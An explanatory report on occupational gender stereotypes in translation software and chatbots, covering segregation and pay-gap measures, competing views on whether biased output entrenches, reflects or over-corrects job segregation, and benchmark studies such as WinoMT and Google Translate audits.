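# Occupational gender stereotypes in language technology and their possible effects on hiring, career choice and pay

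## Job segregation, the pay gap and the language systems in question

The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* says that someone is a doctor without specifying their gender, because the pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". English can leave the gender open with "they are a doctor", but the usual translations are "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", both of which add information that the Turkish lacks. If translation software produces "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse (*o bir hemşire*), the output follows an occupational gender stereotype, which is a belief or learned association that a job belongs to, or suits, one gender.

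Chatbots can produce the same pattern when they draft a job advert or suggest a career. The pattern could occur without affecting people's working lives. Judging whether it has an effect requires knowing how unevenly women and men are already divided between jobs, how large a pay difference is associated with that division, and how the software works.

### How far women and men do different jobs

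Occupational segregation is the uneven distribution of women and men across occupations, whether or not any rule keeps them apart. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from stereotypes, family duties, employers or preference, but the measurement does not depend on the cause.

The usual measure is the dissimilarity index, or Duncan index, after Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan, who compared several rival measures in 1955 and preferred this one:

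$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - m_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all working women who do job $i$, and $m_i$ is the share of all working men who do it. Take an invented economy with three jobs:

| Job | Share of women | Share of men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| C | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, and half of that gives D = 40 per cent. If 40 of every 100 women moved from job A to job C, women would divide 20/30/50, as men do. The sum is halved because each of those women appears in it twice, once in the surplus at A and once in the shortfall at C. Moving 40 of every 100 men from C to A would also make the two distributions match.

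The exchange is hypothetical. With 100 women and 100 men in this economy, it would shrink job A from 80 workers to 40 and expand job C from 60 to 100. D also depends heavily on how finely jobs are classified. If A and C are merged into a single category, that category contains 70 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men, and the index drops to zero although nobody has changed jobs. An index built on 40 broad occupational groups is therefore not comparable with one built on 400 narrow ones.

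In the United States the index fell from 65 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1990, mostly because women entered occupations that men had dominated, but there was little progress after 2000. Across European countries in 2007 it ranged from about 47 per cent in Greece to 64 per cent in Estonia. More recent official figures are grouped by sector, which is the employer's line of business rather than the worker's own job, so an accountant in a hospital is counted in the health sector. Three in ten women in the EU work in education, health and social work, compared with 8 per cent of men, according to the European Parliament's resolution on equal pay, *Gender pay and pension gap in the EU* (2026).

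Those two percentages give a minimum for the sectoral index. With only two categories, "education, health and social work" and "everything else", the percentage of women working in each category differs from the percentage of men by 22 points, so D is 22 per cent. Splitting the categories further can raise the index but never lower it. The European Parliament also puts women at up to 80 per cent of the healthcare and social care workforce, and at no more than 20 per cent of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

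### The raw and the adjusted pay gap

The formula for D does not include pay. Suppose everyone in job A earns €15 an hour, everyone in B €20 and everyone in C €25. Women then average €17.50 and men €21.50. The raw pay gap, the average difference before allowing for anything else, is €4, or 18.6 per cent of men's average pay. The adjusted pay gap, the difference that remains after allowing for occupation, hours, experience and similar factors, is zero because women and men in the same job earn the same.

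If every employer paid women 5 per cent less than men in the same job, the raw gap would rise to 22.7 per cent and the adjusted gap to 5 per cent. If employers instead paid men and women equally in each job but the wages of A and C were swapped, women would earn €22.50 and men €18.50, even though D would still be 40 per cent. Job segregation therefore produces a pay gap only to the extent that women work in lower-paid jobs.

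Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes a raw pay gap, which is the difference between men's and women's average gross hourly earnings as a percentage of men's. It covers full-time and part-time employees in firms with ten or more staff. The European Commission (2026) gives the current figure as 11.1 per cent, down from the 12.2 per cent for 2022 in Eurostat's *Gender statistics*. This means that women earn an average of €88.90 for every €100 that men earn (Yanatma, 2026, *Cost of pay gap in the EU*). The gap ranges from 18.8 per cent in Estonia to −0.8 per cent in Luxembourg, where women earn slightly more than men.

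American agencies measure something different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026) compares the median weekly pay of full-time workers: $1,089 for women and $1,326 for men, a ratio of 82.1 per cent. By the third quarter of 2026 the figures were $1,135 and $1,359, or about 84 cents on the dollar, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026). (The same gap sounds bigger from the other end: men earn 20 per cent more.)

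The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* compares the earnings of women and men who worked full-time all year. The female-to-male earnings ratio in this group fell from 82.7 per cent in 2023 to 80.9 per cent in 2024. The Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs* (2026) reports that it recovered to 84 per cent in 2025. In Marketplace's *Gender wage gap widened in 2024 for second year in a row* (2025), the economist Elise Gould calls the various measures of the gap "all correct", though each may give slightly different results.

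Europe's 11 per cent gap and America's 16 per cent gap are measured differently, so comparing them doesn't show that American employers treat women worse. The American figures leave out part-time workers and use median rather than average pay. They also compare weekly or annual earnings rather than hourly pay, so they include a gap between a man who works 48 hours and a woman who works 40 at the same hourly rate.

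All of these are raw figures. For the EU, Leythienne and Pérez-Julián (2022), in *Gender pay gaps in the European Union*, worked out an adjusted one from Eurostat's 2018 earnings survey, using a standard method called the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition. They first fitted two equations, one for men and one for women, that relate the logarithm of a person's hourly pay to age, education, occupation, years with the current employer, type of contract, full- or part-time work, sector, region, and the size and ownership of the firm. They then split the gap in average log pay like this:

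$$\underbrace{\sum_k \beta^M_k(\bar x^M_k-\bar x^W_k)}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \bar x^W_k(\beta^M_k-\beta^W_k)+(\beta^M_0-\beta^W_0)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

Each $\bar x_k$ is the average of one characteristic among men (M) or women (W). Each $\beta_k$ is the pay associated with that characteristic, and $\beta_0$ is the starting level of each equation. The explained part is the gap that would remain if women were paid for their characteristics at the same rates as men. The unexplained part comes from women and men being paid different amounts for the same characteristics. The adjusted gap is the raw gap minus the explained part.

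The raw gap in 2018 was 14.4 per cent and the adjusted gap 11.2 per cent. Sector accounted for 3.7 percentage points of the raw gap and part-time work for 1.5. Education and occupation narrowed it by 1.0 and 0.7 points, because women in paid work had more schooling than the men and, on average, worked in slightly better-paying occupational groups. Eurostat's *Gender pay gaps in the European Union* (2025) repeats the analysis on data for 2022.

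Adjustment can change how countries rank. In 2018 the raw gap was 20.1 per cent in Germany and 5.5 per cent in Italy, but the adjusted gap was 10.0 per cent in Germany and 10.9 per cent in Italy. Leythienne and Pérez-Julián attribute such reversals to selection. They say that where the women who take jobs are mostly the better educated, their qualifications raise women's average pay and hide a gap between similar workers. The United States has no single equivalent figure, because the adjusted gap depends on which characteristics each economist controls for.

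The survey sorts jobs into broad groups, which hides some of the effect of occupational segregation on European women's pay and makes the result for occupation appear to show no effect. For example, the group "health professionals" includes both doctors and professional nurses, the two jobs in the Turkish sentences. Like the merging of A and C, this grouping puts the difference in pay between the two jobs in the unexplained part.

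It is also one reason Leythienne and Pérez-Julián warn against reading the adjusted gap as a measure of discrimination. Another is that the survey lacks data on things that affect pay, such as total work experience and care for children. The European Parliament, however, takes the unexplained share as "pointing to persistent discrimination". The statisticians have the stronger argument, though the adjusted gap can also understate discrimination. If an employer refuses to promote women into management, the lost pay counts as "explained" by occupation.

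Career advice from software that steered a woman from job C to job A would widen the raw gap but not the adjusted gap. Pay advice that led her to ask for less in the same job would widen both.

### The language systems

Current translation systems are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that developers tune on huge collections of sentences paired with their translations. The system splits the source sentence into words or parts of words and builds the translation one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the source and the translation so far. For *o bir doktor*, it assigns a probability to both "he" and "she", and the output depends on how the two compare.

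A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate words. During training, the model computes probabilities for the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the network to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a network that can continue almost any passage. The network does not store facts, grammar and stereotypes separately; whatever helps to predict the next word shapes the same numbers. Most chatbots pick words partly at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about a model, and researchers who want to measure a skew have to collect many. General-purpose language models can also translate, so they are no longer clearly distinct from translation systems.

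A raw language model is a poor assistant because it only continues text. Given the question "How should I write my CV?", it may well produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training comprises the later stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare pairs of answers and adjust the network towards the preferred kind. They may also work from written rules about tone, safety or fairness. Post-training can weaken a tendency learned from the training text, leave it unchanged or overcorrect it into the opposite tendency, so nobody can infer how a chatbot treats women and men from its training text alone.

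An employer can use a chatbot to draft a job advert and later to summarise or score the applications. An applicant can use one to write a CV, or ask it which jobs to look for and what salary to request. A firm that recruits abroad may put adverts and references through a translation system. Seo and Chung write in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, that AI enters a labour market "that is already gendered", and they list hiring and performance evaluation among the uses where people should ask which biases a system amplifies. They also report that women use generative AI less than men do. This limits how much of a chatbot's career advice reaches women, but it doesn't protect them from screening tools, which employers run whether or not applicants use chatbots themselves.

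AI can also change who works where without any stereotype being involved. Seo and Chung cite an August 2026 survey of over a thousand UK employers, in which 36 per cent of firms had cut entry-level jobs and most of the larger companies gave AI and automation as the cause. If such cuts fall more heavily on jobs that women do, they will change segregation and the pay gap, and anyone looking for the effect of stereotyped output in labour statistics will have to separate it from the effect of the cuts.

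### Two kinds of harm

Researchers who study bias in software distinguish between representational harm, caused by how a group is portrayed, and allocational harm, caused by withholding jobs, pay or other goods from a group. By this definition, a translation that turns every doctor into a man may do representational harm even if nobody loses a job because of it. A screening tool that ranks a woman below an equally qualified man does allocational harm if the employer relies on the ranking and doesn't interview her as a result.

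The same output can cause both representational and allocational harm. Suppose a hospital in London receives a translated reference for a Turkish surgeon, a woman, that calls her "he" throughout. Misdescribing her is already a representational harm. It becomes an allocational one only if the recruiter suspects that the letter is about somebody else and drops her application. Researchers can show that a system portrays doctors as men by counting how often it does so in a sample of its output, but to show that somebody lost a job or earned less as a result, they have to follow what people did with the output.

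## Three views of what stereotyped output does

Researchers and campaigners who work on gender in AI disagree about what happens after a system attaches a gender to a job. On the entrenchment view, the output helps keep women and men in different jobs. On the reflection view, it mostly mirrors a labour market that was already divided by gender for other reasons. On the over-correction view, developers have tried so hard to counter old stereotypes that current models favour women. Few researchers hold any of these views in full, and several whose work supplied a premise for one of them reject its conclusion.

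### Entrenchment

The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists four mechanisms that recur "wherever AI systems make decisions about people". With the step about human behaviour spelled out, they make this argument:

1. Developers train AI systems on text and records from a world that has treated women and men unequally.
2. The systems reproduce the stereotypes in that material, and do so at enormous scale.
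3. People take a score or recommendation from software to be objective, so they question it less, and they act on it when they choose jobs or hire.
4. Some of the output ends up in the training data of later systems.

The conclusion is that stereotyped output holds occupational segregation in place, and that the effect lasts or grows unless somebody intervenes.

Stereotyped output could have a large effect overall even if each output has only a small one. A careers adviser with old-fashioned ideas about gender reaches a few hundred pupils before retiring, but a popular chatbot can give slightly skewed advice to millions of people, none of whom sees enough answers to notice a pattern.

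The premise about an unequal past is the easiest to defend. In UN News' *AI getting women wrong* (2026), Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women describes decades of text in which "women were filed under home and family" and men under business and career. She also blames policy, since only 24 of the 138 countries assessed referred to gender in their national AI strategies. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) had already claimed that software can strengthen stereotypes through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

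The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for it comes largely from research on search engines and images. *Search engines have a gender bias problem* (Devitt, 2022) describes research in which search results promoted gender bias among users and could have influenced hiring decisions. The news site DIGIT reports a study, co-written by Solène Delecourt, in which people who viewed images of occupations online often internalised the biased age cues in them. Reese (2025), who covered the same study for Stanford, reports that language models also amplify inaccurate stereotypes about older women. These findings make an effect on working life plausible, but a change in someone's beliefs does not necessarily change their career.

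Under economic opportunity, the Gender Equity Policy Institute highlights the example of a lender whose pricing model overstated the risk of lending to women. The software did cost women money, but the case involved loan pricing rather than a chatbot and had nothing to do with which jobs suit women.

Seo and Chung hold a conditional version of the entrenchment view, arguing that AI is likely to deepen existing inequalities "without deliberate intervention". Besides biased training data, they point to the unequal division of unpaid care, which leaves women less time to retrain and lowers the standing of work associated with women. They also cite a study in which UK evaluators saw identical CVs prepared with AI and were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. The evaluators themselves held the stereotype, so removing bias from the software would not remove this penalty.

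Machine-translation researchers make a more modest version of the argument. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021), which draws on work by Beatrice Savoldi and colleagues, says that translation errors can contribute to allocational harm because the system is less useful to some people than to others. Suppose an electrician uses translation software to apply for a job in France. The software translates "I am a qualified electrician" as *je suis électricien qualifié*, which is right for a man. A woman needs *électricienne qualifiée*, so she must notice the mistake and correct two words, or send an application that misdescribes her.

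*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) calls this a quality-of-service harm and proposes that systems offer every correct form. The argument doesn't depend on a theory about anyone's beliefs, and researchers can test it directly. *What the Harm?* (2024) set out to quantify the impact with human participants, including European Commission translators and high-school students. Extra editing is a real burden, but it seems unlikely to lead many people to change occupations.

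### The feedback loop

Under the fourth premise, the effect grows instead of staying constant. A model writes "he" for an engineer, somebody publishes the text, a developer collects it, and the next model trains on it. Developers also increasingly train new models on older models' text deliberately because human-written examples are expensive, as Rozado (2026) points out in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*.

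How much this adds depends on the amount of machine-made text in the mix. Suppose that people writing about engineers use "he" 70 per cent of the time, and that every model exaggerates its training text by ten percentage points. A first model, with only human text to learn from, writes "he" 80 per cent of the time. If its output then makes up a fifth of the next model's training text, that text contains 72 per cent "he" and the second model writes 82 per cent. Further rounds bring the figure to 82.5 per cent, where it stops. In general, if human text contains $h$ per cent "he", each model adds $a$ points and a share $f$ of the training text is machine-made, output settles at

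$$h + \frac{a}{1-f}$$

as long as that is below 100. If half the training text were machine-made, the figure would be 90 per cent.

On these assumptions, the loop amplifies the skew, but most of the increase comes from the first model, and the skew then levels off because human writing keeps limiting it. For the skew to keep growing, people would have to change too. If readers absorb the stereotype and write "he" more often themselves, $h$ rises and the skew can grow further. The "self-reinforcing vicious cycle" that Seo and Chung describe therefore depends on the same premise about human behaviour as the rest of the entrenchment view.

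The loop can increase a skew in either direction. If post-training makes each model write "she" more often than its training text does, $a$ is negative and the skew towards women builds up. Rozado, whose results mostly show models favouring women, gives the same warning about synthetic data as the institute.

### Reflection

Occupational stereotypes contain a good deal of accurate information. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, could predict the percentage of women in 50 American occupations from word embeddings, with a correlation of 0.90. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a weaker correlation, 0.57, for British jobs. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the associations followed women's share of occupations as it changed over the decades. The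 reflection view builds on such findings:

1. The gender that a system attaches to a job broadly follows who does that job and what people believe about it.
2. Women and men did different jobs long before the software existed, for reasons much larger than the software.
3. A bias score on test sentences shows that output is skewed. It doesn't show that anybody lost a job, chose a different one or earned less.

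Stereotyped output is then mainly a symptom, and changing it would do little to change who does which job.

History supports the second premise. Occupational segregation in the United States was already falling in the 1970s, and its decline had stalled well before people used chatbots for career advice. Software that had no part in creating segregation could still slow its decline. Economists disagree about the size of the older causes, but that size only limits how much of the segregation could be due to software.

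The first premise is less secure than it looks, because a system's output can correlate highly with women's actual share of jobs and still grossly exaggerate the differences between occupations. If women hold 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the jobs in three occupations, and a system writes "she" 0, 50 and 100 per cent of the time, the correlation is perfect, yet the system never mentions women in the first occupation or men in the third.

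People make the complete argument in online comment threads, but the researchers who supplied its premises don't hold it. Caliskan and colleagues come closest when they write that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". They are sceptical of removing gender associations from embeddings, because they think a system needs to represent the world as it is, including its inequalities. They would instead control what the system does with the information. An analyst needs the stereotypes to work out from historical job adverts whether more men or women did a job, but for judging applicants, they say, "these stereotypes would be bad". Narayanan later took the same position in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, where he argued for treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which of them are acceptable.

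Their paper also gives the other side some support, because it raises the possibility that exposure to ordinary language is enough to pass on prejudice, even without malice or an unjust institution. If so, what people read would matter a great deal, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### What a "bias" score measures

The main source for the third premise is *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). It compares the reasons given in 146 papers on "bias" in language technology with what each paper's method measured or tried to reduce. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harm among their reasons, but only four had a method that dealt with it. Another 23 gave a vague reason or none.

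Papers commonly measured a stereotype and justified doing so by a distant consequence, usually for résumé filtering, that nobody had measured. One paper warned that using embeddings as hiring aids risked "perpetuating problematic biases", but did not specify what those biases were, whom they would hurt or how. Papers on the same task, including machine translation, also used "bias" in different and sometimes inconsistent senses, so two bias scores may measure largely different things.

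Even a well-defined score needs a reference point, and *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), a study of Google Translate's Hungarian–English translations of occupations, proposes several. In an invented example, men are 85 per cent of engineers, the public believes they are 75 per cent, and a system writes "he" for 80 per cent of them. The output is 5 points below men's actual share, 5 points above the public's estimate and 30 points above an even split. A researcher could report any of the three as the result.

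Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, because language is one of the ways societies keep some groups below others. Their count shows that researchers had rarely measured allocational harm by 2020, so their critique is not evidence that stereotyped output is harmless.

### Over-correction

Since then, many researchers have tested models' decisions about people, and many of the results favour women. Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman, and repeated each choice with the genders swapped. For desirable outcomes such as a promotion or a university place, the models picked the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. For undesirable outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, the choices were close to even.

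Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found that every post-trained model they tested favoured women over otherwise identical men. On average the models selected women 13 per cent more often. Human employers in earlier experiments gave women a 4 per cent advantage. The argument built on such results goes like this:

1. When qualifications are equal, current models favour women on average.
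2. The cause is post-training, in which developers tried to remove a bias against women and overshot.
3. Employers who rely on the models will therefore favour women over equally good men.

If so, the older worry points the wrong way, and more correction of the same kind would make matters worse.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their raw versions and found that post-training increased the female advantage by 396 per cent. That percentage is so large partly because the starting point was low; their figures imply a rise from roughly 2.6 to 13.5 per cent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is consistent with this. Of its 13 models, only the old GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten newer ones favoured women and two showed no gap. But in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), seven of ten raw models already had a small, statistically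 significant tilt towards women, and post-training added only a little more.

Researchers who suspect over-correction have mostly said so cautiously. *JobFair*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, used the term "overdebiasing" in 2024. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* says only that higher ratings for women and people of colour "may signal" over-correction. The researchers behind another audit say in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that developers' debiasing "may have overcompensated".

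On his Substack, Rozado calls the source of the skew uncertain. The possible sources he lists in the Manhattan Institute report include pre-training text from elite media and universities, the values of the people who write example answers, the guidelines those people follow, and the hidden instructions that developers add to a chatbot. If a model picked up a preference for women from newspapers, it would be just as skewed without anyone having over-corrected it.

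Wang and colleagues support the first two premises but do not draw the conclusion. They leave open whether the models' preference for women is "rational inference or harmful bias". A recruiter who believes that women face more obstacles might infer, rightly or wrongly, that a woman is more able than a man with the same credentials, and the models do give more credit for the same qualifications when the applicant is a woman. Women's advantage shrinks when a profile contains no work experience. Wang and colleagues are at least as concerned about disabled applicants, whom the models select 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical applicants.

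A model that favours women on average can still disadvantage them in some cases. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared job adverts written in "agentic" language, which stresses ambition and assertiveness, with adverts in "communal" language, which stresses cooperation and support. Across six models, women scored 6.72 out of 10 against the agentic adverts and 7.53 against the communal ones, while men's scores did not change. If male-dominated jobs tend to have agentic adverts, a model could favour women overall and still give them lower scores for those jobs.

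### What the views have in common

The three views are more compatible than they sound. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of one model, OLMo 3, for stories about workers without specifying their gender. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the worker was a woman, and the final odds were about three times those before post-training. In all but the most male-dominated of the 15 jobs, women appeared more often than they do in the American workforce. But the order of the jobs persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

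Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training raised the share of female characters across jobs, but the share remained higher in jobs held mostly by women. The over-correction view describes the high overall share, and the entrenchment view describes the remaining difference between jobs. The reflection view is right that this difference runs in the same direction as in the labour market. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how expert a model sounds when the prompt mentions different groups. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the scores without much changing the order of the groups. Gadhia and colleagues studied one fairly small model writing fiction, so their result can't settle what a screening tool would do, but it shows why a count of female characters and a test for stereotypes can lead to opposite conclusions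 about the same system.

The entrenchment and over-correction views also both assume that employers act on what the software produces, and differ only on who loses as a result. Defenders of the reflection view can challenge both by asking for evidence that the output changed anyone's behavior.

There is also some agreement on practice. Rozado recommends hiding gender from the model and then monitoring how women and men fare as groups. Seo and Chung would welcome at least the monitoring, since they ask whether anyone is tracking gendered effects.

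### The questions that divide them

| Question | Entrenchment | Reflection | Over-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does output exaggerate the labour market? | Yes, along stereotyped lines | Not by much | Yes, but now often in women's favour |
| Does it change what people choose? | Yes, by steering women and men apart | Very little beside older causes | The argument doesn't depend on it |
| Does it change who gets hired? | Yes, to women's cost | Nobody should assume so without evidence from employers | Yes, to men's cost |
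| How much pay is at stake? | Enough to help sustain the gap | Little | Men could lose pay, and the raw gap could narrow |
| What output would be right? | Output that doesn't repeat past inequality | Accurate output where the task calls for facts | The same decision whatever the applicant's gender |

Evidence can answer the first four questions, but the last also depends on values. Gadhia and colleagues, for instance, compare their model with labour statistics but say they don't regard those statistics as a target. A story generator that matched the American workforce exactly would be accurate, but it would still present carpentry as a man's job.

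Wang and colleagues found that the models' preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations. This fits poorly with the entrenchment view, since employers who followed such recommendations would move women towards higher pay. There would be stronger evidence against that view if people randomly assigned stereotyped career advice made the same choices as people given neutral advice, or if firms that adopted screening tools began hiring more women into male-dominated jobs. If successive models became less stereotyped while their training data included more and more machine-made text, that would count against the feedback loop.

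Defenders of the reflection view expect stereotyped output, so finding more of it in test sentences would not refute the view. A trial could refute it by giving two groups of jobseekers or employers output that differed only in its gendering, if the groups then behaved differently enough to change the make-up of an occupation. Output consistently more skewed than both the labour market and popular belief would undermine the claim that systems merely reflect them.

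Evidence against the over-correction view would come from real recruitment. Rozado's tests used fictional candidates and documents written by language models, whereas employers use real CVs, write their own adverts and can overrule the software. If equally qualified women got fewer interviews after firms adopted the same models that prefer them in tests, the older worry about harm to women would have been correct.

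## How translation systems choose a gender for a job title

A Spanish translation of "The doctor is late" has to use either *el doctor*, for a man, or *la doctora*, for a woman, unless the translator rewords the sentence. Researchers can easily check whether translation software exaggerates gender imbalances in the labour market by collecting a few thousand translations and comparing the genders in them with those in the workforce.

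### The likeliest form

The first word of the Spanish sentence, *el* or *la*, sets the doctor's gender. Suppose that 70 per cent of the comparable sentences in the translation system's training text have a male doctor, and that the system has learned this proportion exactly. It then gives *el* a probability of 0.7 and *la* a probability of 0.3.

Translation systems normally use those probabilities to look for the most likely translation, so the output is *el*, and the noun has to be the masculine *doctor* to agree with it. Every user who types the sentence gets the same result, so a 70 per cent skew in the training text becomes a 100 per cent skew in the output. If the software drew the word at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 700 of every 1,000 translations would be masculine and 300 feminine. The same applies to "he" and "she" when a system translates from Turkish into English.

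A translation system that always chooses the majority gender for a job title can exaggerate occupational segregation. If one job is 70 per cent male and another of equal size is 70 per cent female, the dissimilarity index, a measure of segregation, is 40 per cent. In the translations, every worker in the first job would be male and every worker in the second would be female, so the index would be 100 per cent.

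Always choosing the more likely gender minimises errors, which is a good reason to build systems this way. If 70 per cent of the doctors in users' sentences are men, a system that always writes *el* is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A system that chooses at random, writing *el* 70 per cent of the time, is wrong 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). But always writing *el* gives a more distorted picture of doctors as a group, because it presents all of them as men.

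So far the argument predicts exaggeration in both directions, with every engineer a man and every secretary a woman. But training text is not a census. Spanish, French and Greek writers traditionally use the masculine for a mixed group or for a person whose gender they don't know. Suppose that half of all mentions of secretaries are of this generic kind, and that women make up 90 per cent of the secretaries in the other half. The feminine form then appears in only 45 per cent of mentions, and the likeliest form is masculine. In general, if a share $g$ of the mentions is generic and women hold a share $w$ of the jobs, the feminine form wins only when

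$$(1-g)\,w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a translation system picks whichever form of a job title is more common in its training text. Suppose also that generic mentions, which refer to no particular person, use the masculine form, and that the other mentions match the shares of men and women in the job. With no generic mentions, the system picks the feminine form if women hold more than half of the jobs. If 30 per cent of mentions are generic, women need to hold more than 71 per cent.

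### Guessing and overriding

When the text leaves the gender open, the system has to guess. *El doctor* and *la doctora* are equally valid Spanish translations of "the doctor", so a bias appears only over many translations.

A translation system can choose the wrong gender even when the text states the right one. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" identifies the doctor as a woman. Using the masculine *el doctor* in Spanish is therefore a mistranslation whatever the share of men among doctors, so researchers can count such errors without labour statistics.

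### Google Translate against the labour statistics

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) tested how Google Translate guesses gender. They put 1,019 job titles from American labour statistics into simple sentences in 12 languages, such as the Hungarian *ő egy…* ("he or she is a…"), and translated them into English. They used a lenient standard, counting the output as biased only if "he" appeared more often than men's share of the workforce would predict.

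On average, 58.9 per cent of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8 per cent a female one and 15.9 per cent a neutral one. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun. Women's average share of the jobs was 35.9 per cent. Comparing that with 11.8 per cent is a little unfair to Google, since many translations had no gendered pronoun. Among the translations with a gendered pronoun, "she" made up 16.6 per cent, still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

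Prates and colleagues found no correlation between the share of "she" among gendered pronouns in the translations and women's share of jobs. "She" made up 3 per cent of these pronouns in architecture and engineering, where women held 16 per cent of the jobs, and 36 per cent in healthcare support, where they held 87 per cent. In construction, however, "she" made up 12 per cent, while women held 3 per cent of the jobs. If the software had only exaggerated existing segregation, "she" would have made up less than 3 per cent in construction.

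The results differed greatly by source language. In translations from Finnish and Hungarian, "she" made up 37 or 38 per cent of gendered pronouns, about the same as women's share of the jobs, but in translations from Turkish it made up 4 per cent. The job list and the target language were the same each time, so the American labour market cannot explain the difference, which must come from how the system had learned each pair of languages. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) later confirmed the Turkish result on four commercial systems. They used female pronouns in between 1.1 per cent (Google) and 5.1 per cent (Systran) of their translations of occupations, although women made up about 32 per cent of the workforce in Turkey and 47 per cent in the United States. The systems consistently used "she" for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians.

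In December 2018 Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. It said its model had learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". This is a better explanation of why the model used "she" for nurses than of why it used "she" for so few other workers.

Anna Farkas and Renáta Németh repeated the Hungarian test in April 2020 with 742 occupations, in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They left out job titles that reveal a gender. The earlier study had included one for a nurse, *ápolónő*, which ends in the Hungarian word for "woman", so "she" was the correct translation. Farkas and Németh also used Google's document translator, which still gave only one pronoun per sentence.

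Farkas and Németh's measure takes into account the argument for choosing the most likely form. If women hold 60 per cent of the jobs in an occupation and a system can give only one answer, "she" misrepresents 40 per cent of the workers and "he" misrepresents 60 per cent. Because some error is unavoidable, they count only the excess, so "he" scores (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5 and "she" scores zero. A system that always chose the majority gender would count as free of bias, even though it turned every majority into 100 per cent. Their results therefore include only errors beyond that amplification.

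Google Translate gave the wrong pronoun for 35 per cent of occupations when its choices were compared with the Hungarian census. It wrote "he" for 67 per cent of the jobs held mostly by women and "she" for 14 per cent of those held mostly by men. The last two figures were 73 and 22 per cent when the comparison used American statistics.

Farkas and Németh also had Hungarians rate 100 of the occupations from very masculine to very feminine. Only a fifth of respondents said they had judged by the proportion of women and men in the job, while nearly half had gone by the physical abilities it requires. The translations differed from the public's ratings for 20 per cent of these jobs and from the census for 30 per cent, so they were closer to perception than to fact. This gap is about ten jobs and the sample wasn't representative, so the evidence is weak by itself, but a later study of other languages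 supports the same conclusion.

### When the text states the gender

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the standard test of whether a translation system overrides the gender given in a sentence. It has 3,888 English sentences like the one about the doctor and the nurse. Each includes a worker whose gender the system has to carry over into the target language, and in nearly all of them a pronoun shows that gender. Men and women appear equally often, as do stereotyped and counter-stereotyped roles. A program finds the worker in the translation and identifies the gender from the article or the word ending. It agreed with native speakers 87 per cent of the time, while the speakers agreed with one another 90 per cent of the time.

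The researchers tested four commercial systems and two academic ones on translation into eight languages. Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6 per cent of the French sentences, 53.1 per cent of the Spanish and 37.7 per cent of the Russian. The highest score was Microsoft's 74.1 per cent in German. Many of the scores were no better than random guessing between two genders, although people find the sentences easy.

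Every commercial system also did better when the worker's gender fitted the stereotype. For Google, the gap was 21 points in Spanish and 38 in Hebrew on F1, an accuracy score that penalises both missed and false cases.

Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. The pronoun already gave the gender, so the adjectives added no information, yet Google's accuracy in choosing the gender rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian. The system was apparently responding to words that tend to accompany women or men, and often failed to link "her" to the right person.

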